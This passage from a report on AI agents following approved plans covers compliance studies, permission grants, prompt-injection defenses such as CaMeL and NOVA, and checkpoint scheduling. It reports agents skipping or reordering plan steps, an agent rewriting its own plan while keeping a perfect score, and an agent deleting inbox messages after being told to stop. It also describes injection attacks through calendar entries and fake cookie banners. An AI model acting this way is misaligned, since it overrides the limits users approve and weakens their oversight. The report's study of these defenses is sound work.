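Departures at different steps are not independent if they share a cause. Suppose an agent misreads the plan at the start of one run in 50 and departs from it at half of that run's steps, but follows it exactly in the other 49 runs. The agent still follows the plan at 99% of steps on average, but 98% of its runs contain no departure.

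Averages over different models and tasks can also mislead. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on carrying out complete arithmetic procedures. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. If every step had carried the same independent risk of error, it would have fallen to about 0.02%. The real figure is a thousand times higher, probably because the average combines models that fail almost immediately with models that seldom fail.

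### Carrying out a correct plan

To measure execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn, they told the model which word to look up, and it had to add that word's number to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and didn't have to plan.

Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total in fewer than half of its runs within 15 turns.

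The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more errors a model's history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this was also true of larger models. Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, did not get worse even when all their earlier answers were wrong.

Errors also aren't independent when one mistake makes later ones more likely. This doesn't lower the chance of a perfect run, which has no earlier mistakes, but it makes imperfect runs worse. If an agent makes one wrong call while building a list of accounts, the person checking it has reason to look for more.

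The researchers also measured how many steps a thinking model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among the leading models of mid-2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and complete 50 steps correctly 99.5% of the time. Panda and colleagues found much steeper declines, but they didn't test any GPT-5, Claude or Gemini models.

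So a good model can probably follow a simple list of forty instructions without losing its place. But the dictionary task gave the model no reason to depart from the plan, because it involved no error messages, no missing data, and no alternative that might have looked better.

Longer tasks are still harder in more realistic settings. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on phone apps, GPT-5 completed 43.6% of tasks that needed up to five steps and 14.1% of those that needed more than ten. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D scenes, scores for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also fell as the number of stages grew. These results measure success at the task, which an agent can fail even if it follows its plan exactly.

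### Programming agents with a four-phase plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix reported bugs in real software. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and test the patch. They ran four models with this plan, with six variations of it, and with no plan. The plan was text in the agent's instructions, and no software enforced it.

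They assigned each action to a phase and calculated three fractions for each run. Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear at all. Order is the share of planned phases that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent adds other kinds of work. The overall score is their geometric mean:

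PC = (coverage · order · fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the patch without any tests skips half of the plan but still gets an overall score of 0.63. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity.

Here is how the same formula would score four invented runs of the account task, with each of the six lines as a phase:

| What the agent does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Score |
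|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all six lines but searches for two months without activity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Follows all six lines and also makes a backup | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Deletes the accounts and then sends the notices | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Deletes the accounts and sends no notices | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.89 |

The run with the wrong query gets a perfect score, while making a backup the manager would welcome lowers the score about as much as deleting the accounts too early. The score is useful for checking whether agents follow the outline of a plan, but not whether the manager would have objected to what they did.

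Liu and colleagues report average scores, not the share of runs that broke the plan. Devstral-small, a coding model, consistently followed the phases in order but often added work, such as running the software's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped phases or reordered them. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which looks like sensible adaptation.

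For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs complied with the plan significantly more than failed ones. This doesn't prove that compliance helped, because a run that breaks down early neither reaches the plan's later phases nor fixes the bug. All four models fixed fewer bugs when the plan was removed, which is better evidence.

However, without the plan, each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had not fixed with the standard plan. Between 4 and 16 per model remained when the researchers counted only bugs with consistent results over repeated runs. In these cases, the agent with a plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers warn that the models may have seen some of these fixes during training.

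### Reminders and incomplete plans

As an agent works, its context fills up with file contents and error messages, and the original plan may have less influence. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the standard plan every five steps. Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three models, but all four fixed more bugs. Reminders can therefore improve results without taking any of the user's attention.

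Compliance was incomplete even with reminders, averaging about 0.92 for Devstral-small, 0.84 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.76 for GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.71 in successful runs and 0.42 in failed ones. On a smaller set of 31 harder bugs, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, compliance averaged 13% lower across all the plan settings.

In two of the variations, the researchers removed either the reproduction test or the final test from the plan. They conclude that a plan missing one of these phases does more harm than no plan. With no plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini followed habits from their training, which often included the missing phase. When the plan left out only the reproduction test, they wrote one less consistently than with no plan. When the plan left out the final test, GPT-5 mini did much worse because it no longer caught and corrected its bad patches.

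The result for DeepSeek-R1 is harder to interpret because, in 349 cases without the reproduction phase, it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format and the run eventually stopped. Those failures show that changing the plan can disrupt a model's behavior in unexpected ways, but not that the model needed the reproduction test.

An approved plan could cause the same trouble for the manager. Suppose the agent would normally make a backup before a large deletion, but the six-line plan she is reviewing doesn't mention one. The omission is hard for her to notice, and her approval may lead the agent to treat the plan as complete and skip the backup.

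Adding steps to a plan also has risks. When the plan began with running the existing tests, DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, probably because the long test output distracted it. Adding a final step to summarize the changes had little effect on most models.

### Plans that agents declare for themselves

The plans in Liu's study came from developers, but an agent product usually asks the user to approve a plan the agent wrote. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on simulated household tasks, software bugs and two sets of website tasks. Each agent declared a plan and then chose one action at a time with the plan in its context.

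A rule-based program compared the agent's actions with its declared steps. A run counted as following its plan only if every step the program could check appeared in the declared order. The program ignored extra actions between steps. It could therefore detect omitted or reordered steps, but it would pass an agent that completed its plan and then also deleted staff accounts.

Agents kept to their plans in 22% to 27% of household runs, depending on the model. The rates were 28% to 45% on Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, and 12% to 25% on software bugs. They were higher on the other website tasks, at 42% to 68% in the results table, although the paper's text gives 66% to 69%.

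DeepSeek-V4-Flash departed from longer plans more often. On Mind2Web, it kept to 73% of plans with fewer than four steps, 39% of those with four or five, 31% of those with six or seven and 10% of those with eight to ten. If the steps were independent, these results would mean that it kept to each step about 80% of the time and would keep to an entire six-step plan in 26% of runs.

These rates probably exaggerate how often an agent chose to depart from its plan. Each run had a limit of 24 actions, so an agent could run out of actions before it reached the last steps. Longer plans also tend to be for harder tasks. An agent might also skip a step that had become unnecessary, such as opening a drawer that was already open.

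People can disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71 of them. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. In Liu's study, people and software agreed almost perfectly (0.99), but they only had to name the phase that an action belonged to.

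### When the agent may change its own plan

Oota and colleagues distinguish four planning patterns. A predefined plan is fixed before the agent starts. In a sequential plan, the agent may revise the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and each subgoal into smaller steps. In a search plan, the agent writes several plans, tries them and picks the best attempt.

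In ordinary runs on Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 57% of its sequential plans, 29% of its predefined plans and 15% of its hierarchical plans. Hierarchical plans averaged about ten steps and sequential plans about four, so length may explain much of the gap between those two. Length doesn't explain why the agent kept so few of its predefined plans, which averaged fewer than five steps and were supposed to stay fixed.

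The researchers also built a separate program for each pattern, which controls the order of the work. They then measured adherence, the share of the plan's steps that the agent completed. If the agent had explicitly revised its plan, they instructed the model that judged adherence to use the revised version. The table shows the averages for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Pattern | Household: steps completed | Household: tasks solved | Software: steps completed | Software: tasks solved |
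|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 87% | 56% | 30% | 37% |
| Sequential | 100% | 63% | 100% | 40% |
| Hierarchical | 81% | 84% | 16% | 44% |
| Search | 100% | 92% | 93% | 40% |

The sequential agent completed its entire plan on every software task but solved only 40% of them. Its adherence was probably perfect because it was scored against a plan that it could rewrite along the way. This scoring is a reasonable way to judge whether an agent does what it last said it would do, but it protects the manager poorly because she approved the first version. If the agent replaces "send the notice to every owner" with "skip the notices" and then skips them, it still gets a perfect score.

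The hierarchical agent had the highest success rate on software bugs but completed the smallest share of its plan. The steps an agent skips may therefore be unnecessary.

A model rated the household plans before execution, but its ratings didn't predict success well either. The correlation was never above about 0.18.

### How older planners noticed that a plan had stopped working

STRIPS was a 1971 planner for Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Shakey's wheels slipped and objects weren't where its model of the room placed them, so its developers needed a way to detect when the plan no longer fitted the world. Sinha and colleagues nonetheless write that once someone has formalized a task, for example as a STRIPS plan, a program can execute it without trouble.

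Like a plan in PDDL, a STRIPS plan specifies the preconditions and effects of each action. The simplest monitor checks the preconditions of the next action and stops if one is false. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972), Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson arranged the plan in a triangle table, which records which later actions depend on each fact and whether an earlier action supplies it. From this table, the robot's software could work out everything that had to be true for the rest of the plan to succeed, not just the next action.

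A simplified version for the last part of the account task might look like this:

| Next action | What must be true for the rest of the plan to work |
|---|---|
| Build the list | The agent can read and delete accounts, and the mail server works |
| Send the notices | The list is complete, the mail server works, and the agent can delete accounts |
| Delete the accounts | The list is complete, the owners have their notices, and the agent can delete accounts |
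| None, the task is done | The owners have their notices, and the accounts are gone |

After each action, the monitor checks the rows from the bottom up for the first one in which everything is true. If a colleague has already sent the notices, the agent can go straight to the deletion. If someone has damaged the list, the agent rebuilds it. If the mail server has failed and the owners haven't received their notices, no row fits and the agent has to make a new plan.

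The second row also shows the advantage of checking later steps as well as the next action. Sending a notice doesn't require permission to delete accounts. But if the agent has lost that permission, the monitor stops it before it tells 4,812 owners about a deletion it can't carry out.

The manager's plan has no such conditions, and neither line 5 nor line 6 makes the deletion depend on the notices. Most people would read the plan as if it did, and a language model might do the same and check. But software can't check this until someone defines a testable condition, as with the open support cases in line 3. The two people who disagreed about 29 of the 100 household runs had the same difficulty with much simpler plans.

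A monitor that checks formal conditions can also miss errors. If the designer defines a complete list as one that contains every account the query returned, the monitor will accept the list with the empty login fields.

### Plans that a person has approved

Liu and colleagues measured whether agents followed plans they were instructed to follow, and Oota and colleagues measured whether agents followed plans they had declared. Users didn't approve the plans in either study, so the rates may not apply to an agent told that its user has accepted a plan and expects to hear about changes. They may also not apply to the strongest current agents, because Liu's models date from 2025 and Oota's were fairly small.

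The studies also don't show how many of the departures a user would have refused. The agents had no user to ask, so we can't tell how often they would have requested re-approval. An agent that changes half of its plans but always asks first could be safer than one that changes 5% of them without asking.

It is also unclear whether agents follow a user's changes to a plan as closely as the rest of it. Liu and colleagues tried moving the reproduction test to after the patch. DeepSeek-V3, which often skipped that test anyway, frequently went straight to the patch as instructed, but Devstral-small still wrote the test first. An agent's own plan probably reflects its habits, whereas a user edits the plan because she wants something different. If the manager adds a thirty-day wait before the deletion, the agent may be more likely to skip that step than any other, unless the developer enforces it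 in software.

Researchers could test this by having people edit and approve plans, recording every departure the agent makes from them, and asking the same people which departures they would have allowed. They should ask before revealing how each run ended, because a good result can make a reckless shortcut look sensible.

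## How can an approved plan limit what the agent does afterwards?

If the manager's plan exists only as text in the agent's context, it describes the work but doesn't enforce limits, such as a thirty-day wait she has added. When separate software checks each action against the plan and blocks those that don't fit, the plan also determines what the agent is permitted to do.

Yan recounts a case without such software, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Coding agents can also fail to follow instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude Code, with controls built into the program. A built-in rule can block every command that matches a pattern, regardless of the model's output.

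*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as a part of the user's authority that she delegates to an agent under stated conditions. An approval either permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. The paper also distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what it is permitted to do. The support team's agent can reach every customer record, but the manager agreed only to removing inactive accounts.

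### Turning six lines into limits

To turn the plan into a grant, someone has to translate it into permitted operations, targets and limits. For the account task, the result might look like this:

| Lines of the plan | Permitted operation | Permitted targets | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Read | Accounts, invoices and support cases | Writes only to one temporary table |
| 4 and 5 | Send email | Owners of the listed accounts | One notice each, at most 500 in total |
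| 6 | Delete | Listed accounts whose owners have had the notice for thirty days | At most 500, last login before 1 October 2024 |

The manager approves this table along with the plan. Before each tool call, a program works out what the call would do and compares it with the table. If the call fits, it runs without a prompt. If it doesn't, the program holds the call and prompts the manager for re-approval, showing her the difference. She can refuse, allow this one call, or change the limit for the rest of the task.

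The program would stop the agent in the example at call 36. The prompt might then read, "You allowed 500 notices. The agent is trying to send 4,812. Of these accounts, 1,900 have no login date." This is far easier to judge than a raw command, because it starts from a number the manager chose. The program should do this counting rather than the agent, which built the faulty list. The cap has to cover notices as well as deletions. Otherwise, the agent would notify 4,812 owners of a deletion that the program would then stop.

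The wording of the cut-off date matters too. An account with an empty login field fails the test "last login before 1 October 2024", because it has no date to compare, but passes the test "no login since 1 October 2024". The first wording would therefore catch the error even if nobody had thought about empty fields. Neither wording protects the customer whose software connects every night, because her last login was three years ago.

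### Keeping the limits intact

A limit can get lost between the approved table and the system that carries out the action. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The software records this correctly but then gives the agent a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that permission, finds it valid, and would deliver the summary to Bob as well. They write the requirement as:

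α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E is the set of effects they allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The credentials and checks must allow only effects in ⟦P⟧. In the account task, a database password that lets the agent delete any customer breaks this requirement unless another program enforces the cap.

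If a plan limits a total, such as the number of items bought, the agents need a shared record of how much has been used. Otherwise, two agents that each have permission to buy one item can together buy two, although the user wanted one. Zhou and Zhang suggest reserving part of the total before each action, so that no other agent can use it. They also recommend keeping the reservation when a request times out, because the action may have gone through. If the mail server times out after a batch of 300 notices, the program should check whether they were sent before the agent sends them again.

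The approved call must also be the one that runs. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores the tool's name, its inputs and the records they refer to while a request waits for approval, then resumes from that stored copy. Storing only the command would not be enough in the account task, because the command deletes whatever is in the temporary table, and the table could change before the manager approves the request.

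An agent can sometimes depart from an approved plan without the system needing to prompt the user. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes a system that compares each call with the planned sequence of tools and has a language model classify any departure. Skipping a step is acceptable if the agent already has the information, but a call with no legitimate connection to the task is suspicious. The system also limits where a value may come from, such as the user's exact words or the output of a named tool. Classifying departures could greatly reduce the number of prompts, but the model can make mistakes.

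An agent also needs to be able to fill in details without letting the material it reads widen the plan's limits. Zhou and Zhang contrast getting Alice's address from a trusted directory with following an instruction in a document to copy Bob. The address fills in a detail that the user left open, but copying Bob would add a new recipient, so that request has to go to someone with the authority to approve it.

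### One approval for a chemistry experiment

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested this kind of grant on a real laboratory instrument. Their agent chose which chemical samples to measure from a plate with 28 small wells, and in what order. A researcher approved the goal, the method, the permitted wells and a maximum number of injections, each of which measures one sample. She then had to switch the agent on separately. Software checked every request before it reached the instrument, and the agent worked for up to 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from her.

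The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled the agent. Most of the others were repeated requests or conflicts over a busy instrument. None of the 12 involved an unapproved method or would have exceeded the budget. The experiment shows that one approval can cover hours of physical work, but it doesn't show how well the software would contain an agent that tried to depart from its plan.

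In the most informative failure, people bypassed the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving a budget of 20 injections, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the budget to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the stored record. People will probably edit limits directly if that is easier than getting them re-approved.

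### Fixing the steps before the agent reads anything

The account plan is also open to attack, because line 3 has the agent read customer messages. Some designs deal with this by settling the sequence of actions before the agent reads any untrusted content.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls and then carries them out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says. The pattern also offers no protection if the user's own request contains the planted instruction, for instance because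 he copied it from a website.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version that checks the finished plan against security policies before anything runs and then keeps it unchanged. A person could approve the plan at the same point. The agent could not later skip, add or reorder steps, which prevents several kinds of drift that researchers have measured.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, also controls the data that moves between steps. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one language model receives the trusted request and writes a plan as a small program in a restricted form of Python. Another model reads untrusted content and extracts values from it, but can't call tools or give instructions to the planner. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks these labels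 and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a customer's message tricks the reading model into returning private case notes as the text of the notice. Under plan-then-execute alone, the agent would mail them to thousands of people. CaMeL can block the mailing if a policy allows case notes to go only to the support team. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that controlling only which tools an agent may use wouldn't prevent this, because an agent allowed to send mail can put sensitive data in an ordinary-looking message.

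CaMeL guarantees only that the program runs as written and that its data obeys the policies. It doesn't catch mistakes in the program itself, such as treating an empty login field as "never logged in". Someone also has to write the policies, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that some features of Python make it hard to check a plan thoroughly in advance. Some tasks also have steps that depend on untrusted text. If the manager asks the agent to do whatever each customer's message requests, no planner can write the steps before reading the messages.

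### What a fixed plan costs on a computer screen

Agents that use a mouse and keyboard normally choose each action after looking at the screen, which a fixed plan doesn't allow. NOVA (Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action) adapts CaMeL to these agents. Its planner has no access to the screen, so it writes one plan with a branch for each situation it can predict. While the plan runs, a separate model checks the screen for specific details, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The result determines which branch the agent follows but can't create a new one.

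Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The table covers tasks that an ordinary agent built on the same screen-reading model had already solved:

| Design | Screen-reading model | Solved with one plan | Solved by at least one of several plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without NOVA's planning method | UI-TARS | 4 of 60 | 11 of 60 (three plans) |
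| NOVA | UI-TARS | 25 of 60 | 39 of 60 (five plans) |
| NOVA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 of 109 | 62 of 109 (five plans) |

The paper's summary reports that NOVA keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models when the best of five plans counts. With one plan, the figure is 28%. A benchmark can reset the computer after each failure and count the best attempt, but the manager can't do that when deleting accounts.

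These figures make NOVA look somewhat worse than it is, because they leave out tasks that only NOVA solved. Across all 339 tasks that OSWorld can grade automatically, NOVA with UI-TARS solved 51 with one plan, and the ordinary agent solved 60. However, the researchers stopped the ordinary agents after 15 steps to save time and money. Claude's published score with 50 steps is 58.1%, well above the 37.7% it reached here, so NOVA with a strong model probably falls further behind the ordinary agent than the table shows. Results depended mainly on the planner, and all the planners dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may narrow the gap.

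NOVA is also vulnerable to an attack that the researchers call branch steering. Most plans include a step for closing cookie banners. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner, and the agent then clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site without taking any action outside the plan. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, but attacks got past both defenses.

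Foerster and colleagues mention that a user could inspect or approve such a plan before it runs. But the average plan has 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, and roughly half of it deals with situations that don't arise in a given run. A support manager would need a summary, and she would again have to trust that it was accurate.

### What Claude Code's auto mode compares an action with

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every subscription plan. Auto mode uses a classifier built on a language model. The classifier caught most of the planted commands that human testers approved, but it doesn't check actions against an approved plan.

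According to Anthropic, the classifier doesn't check read-only tools or edits to files inside the project folder. For everything else, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. The classifier first applies general block rules, such as one against mass deletion of cloud storage, then a short list of exceptions, and finally considers what the user asked for.

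Auto mode checks actions against general rules and the user's request. Anthropic doesn't describe it comparing actions with an approved plan. Its classifier wouldn't receive a plan the agent wrote as ordinary text unless the plan also appeared in a tool call or a user message.

Auto mode's decisions depend heavily on the user's own words. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate copies of the code, and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode blocks this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. *Ajar* (2026), an independent test of several defenses, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the user's input explicitly instructed the agent to make it.

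The manager could therefore type "delete at most 500 accounts" and expect the classifier to take that limit into account. But the classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's queries, so a command that deletes everything in a temporary table looks the same to it whether the table holds 430 accounts or 4,812.

Anthropic also examined dangerous actions its classifier had allowed. In most of them, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite a shared project's history. An approved list of operations and targets would leave less room for this mistake.

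When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and normally looks for a safer way to continue without asking for re-approval. The user hears about the block only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. This reduces interruptions, but a user who isn't watching may not learn that the agent tried to depart from the plan.

Users who want a firm limit can add their own rules. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that rules to deny an action or always ask about it apply before the classifier. These rules match patterns, such as a command or a file path. They can stop every deletion, but limiting deletions to 500 accounts would need additional code to count them.

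### Rules that users write beforehand

A user could also set general rules once and apply them to every task. In Yan's August 2026 experiment, one group of the 113 participants did this before supervising the simulated day of 18 actions. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

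Some of the other participants decided whether to approve all 18 actions, and the rest reviewed only the ten that a model sent them. Those ten included all seven actions that went beyond the assigned tasks. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, this model couldn't block an action itself.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
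| Excessive actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action. It was also 14.5 points lower than the rate under automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

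Few necessary actions failed in any group, so this result didn't come from letting more useful work through at the same level of caution. People who had to approve every action stopped 5.9% of the necessary ones, and those with automated review stopped 3.1%. Yan later added some participants to the rules group without random assignment. In the original random sample, that group completed 3.8 percentage points more of the necessary actions than people who had to approve every action, but blocked 25 points fewer of the excessive ones.

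The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which sent the decision back to the user, who usually said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, users approved 133 individually and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

Part of the high approval rate is a selection effect, since people who chose "never" received no prompts in that category and those who remained were probably more permissive. But this can't explain all of it, because 60% of all excessive actions, prompted or not, went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. People may have assumed that an action that reached them had already passed their own rules. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, so this is only a guess.

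The categories were also very broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass she hadn't. A limit taken from a plan could have allowed that one ride and no other spending. The experiment is therefore evidence of problems with general rules and the "ask" setting, but much weaker evidence about limits for a particular task. Narrower rules may not fix every problem, though. Every action that involved private data was excessive, so "never" would have been the right rule for that category, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask".

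### How tight should the limits be?

Narrow limits bring back the frequent requests that plan approval was supposed to avoid, and wide limits allow almost anything. Suppose a correct list would contain 430 accounts. The manager's cap then has these effects:

| Cap on deletions | Correct list of 430 | Faulty list of 4,812 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Stops and asks | Stops and asks |
| 500 | Runs | Stops and asks |
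| 5,000 | Runs | Runs |

Only the cap of 500 distinguishes the two lists. The manager can choose that cap because she expects a few hundred accounts, but she would have to guess at one for a task she had never done before.

Each additional limit can also stop a harmless run. If a run that the manager would accept has a 5% chance of breaking any one limit, and the limits are independent, six limits would cause an unnecessary request in 26% of such runs. With forty limits, one fixing the exact form of each call, the figure would be 87%. She would soon treat these requests like any other prompts, including the one about 4,812 notices.

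A very wide limit may also affect how an agent works, even when the agent never reaches it. When Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues replayed their chemistry data with a budget large enough to measure every well, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best sample at its 21st injection. With smaller budgets, it typically found that sample at about the seventh. The researchers ran the large budget only once.

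Developers can avoid some approval requests by limiting what the agent can change and letting it choose the method. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a debugging task in which the agent may read the code, edit a test and run it in an isolated environment. The agent may try a different repair without asking, but it can't change passwords or release the software. In the account task, the agent could rewrite all of its queries as long as they only read data, but it would need new approval to delete a 501st account.

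An agent can also look for a plan that needs fewer permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe this as choosing, from the plans that do the job well enough, one that needs only permissions the user has already granted. If one plan uploads the customer list to an outside service and another filters it inside the database, the agent should pick the second and never ask the user about uploading. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, an agent that plans this way. In one example, it had to summarize a day's appointments and find a link in an email, and it chose a plan that needed no privileged tool calls and so no extra consent from the user.

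Zhou and Zhang also suggest granting permission in stages. The manager would first let the agent read the database, and then approve the deletion with limits based on what it found. This spares her from guessing the limits, but the agent might propose a cap of 4,812 because its own query returned that number. If she accepts the figure without comparing it with what she expected, the limit will allow every deletion on the faulty list. She would do better to write down her own estimate before she sees the agent's.

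## Where should checkpoints be placed?

Limits drawn from a plan stop the agent only when it breaks one. A list of 430 accounts stays under the manager's cap even if they are the wrong accounts. To find a mistake like that, she has to check the work, and each check takes time even when nothing is wrong. If she checks too late, the agent may have made twenty calls that rely on a faulty query or already deleted the accounts.

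Horvitz's rule weighs asking against acting for one decision. Jieyu Zhou and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology extended the idea to a sequence of steps in *When Should Users Check?*, presented at a human-computer interaction conference in April 2026. Their model finds the checkpoints that should let a user complete a task correctly in the least time.

### Confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing

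The researchers began by watching eight people use three existing agents on five tasks, such as filling an online grocery cart and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the tasks, people checked the result only when the agent had finished, and seven of the eight were unhappy with this. When a result was wrong, they usually read the record from the beginning until they found the first error.

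The researchers call this cycle CDCR, for confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. If the manager reviews the account task after line 4 and sees that the list is wrong, she inspects lines 1 and 2, finds the mistake in line 2 and tells the agent how to fix it. The agent then repeats lines 2, 3 and 4. If she had checked after line 2, the agent would have had to repeat only that line.

In the mathematical model of this cycle, the agent follows a fixed sequence of steps and has a known chance of getting each one right. Once a step is wrong, everything after it is wrong too. The user recognizes a wrong state whenever she looks at one. The agent can always go back and redo a step, and the only drawback is the time it takes.

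The program can recalculate the schedule whenever the plan changes, so the fixed sequence is not a serious restriction. The assumptions that users catch every error and that every step can be redone are much harder to defend, at least for the account deletion.

### The formula

Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i and will check next after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

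T(i, j) = C + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σ F(i, m) · [(m − i) · D + K + (j − m + 1) · R + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The other symbols are:

- C is the time the user takes to confirm whether the current state is right.
- P(i, j) is the chance that all the steps after i, up to and including j, are right.
- F(i, m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one.
- D is the time to inspect one step during diagnosis.
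- K is the time to explain the correction.
- R is the time the agent takes to redo one step.
- V(j) is the expected remaining time after step j if the user follows the best schedule from there.

She always spends C on the check. If everything is right, she continues from step j. If step m is the first wrong one, she inspects the steps from i + 1 to m and explains the correction. The agent then redoes steps m to j, and the part she has verified ends at step m − 1.

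The researchers leave K out when they compare schedules, because someone has to fix each error no matter when the user finds it. They also let C, D and R vary by step. The formula excludes the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under every schedule.

A program works backwards from the last step, because the value of a check depends on the best schedule after it. V is zero once the user has verified the last step, because nothing remains to be done. The program then finds the best choice from each earlier step in turn until it reaches the start. This method, called dynamic programming, solves a long problem by storing the answers to shorter ones.

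### Five steps, worked backwards

The paper's example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

If the user has verified step 4, she can only check after step 5. Call the expected time x. The check takes one unit. With probability 0.15, step 5 is wrong, and she spends one unit on diagnosis, waits one unit for the agent to redo the step, and is back where she started:

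x = 1 + 0.15 · (1 + 1 + x)

This gives x = 1.3 / 0.85, or about 1.53.

If she has verified step 3, she can wait until the end or add a check after step 4. For waiting, the calculation is:

x = 1 + 0.15 · (1 + 2 + x) + 0.1275 · (2 + 1 + 1.53)

The 0.15 is the chance that step 4 is wrong, in which case the agent has to redo two steps. The 0.1275 is 0.85 × 0.15, the chance that step 4 is right and step 5 is wrong. The result is 2.39. With the extra check, the expected time is:

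1 + 0.85 · 1.53 + 0.15 · (1 + 1 + 2.39) = 2.96

The extra check makes the task about 0.57 units longer on average. The user has to confirm once more in the 85% of cases where step 4 is right, which adds 0.85 units on average. She saves one unit of diagnosis or redoing in the 27.75% of cases where either step is wrong, so the net increase is 0.85 − 0.2775 = 0.5725 units.

The same calculation gives the rest of the schedule:

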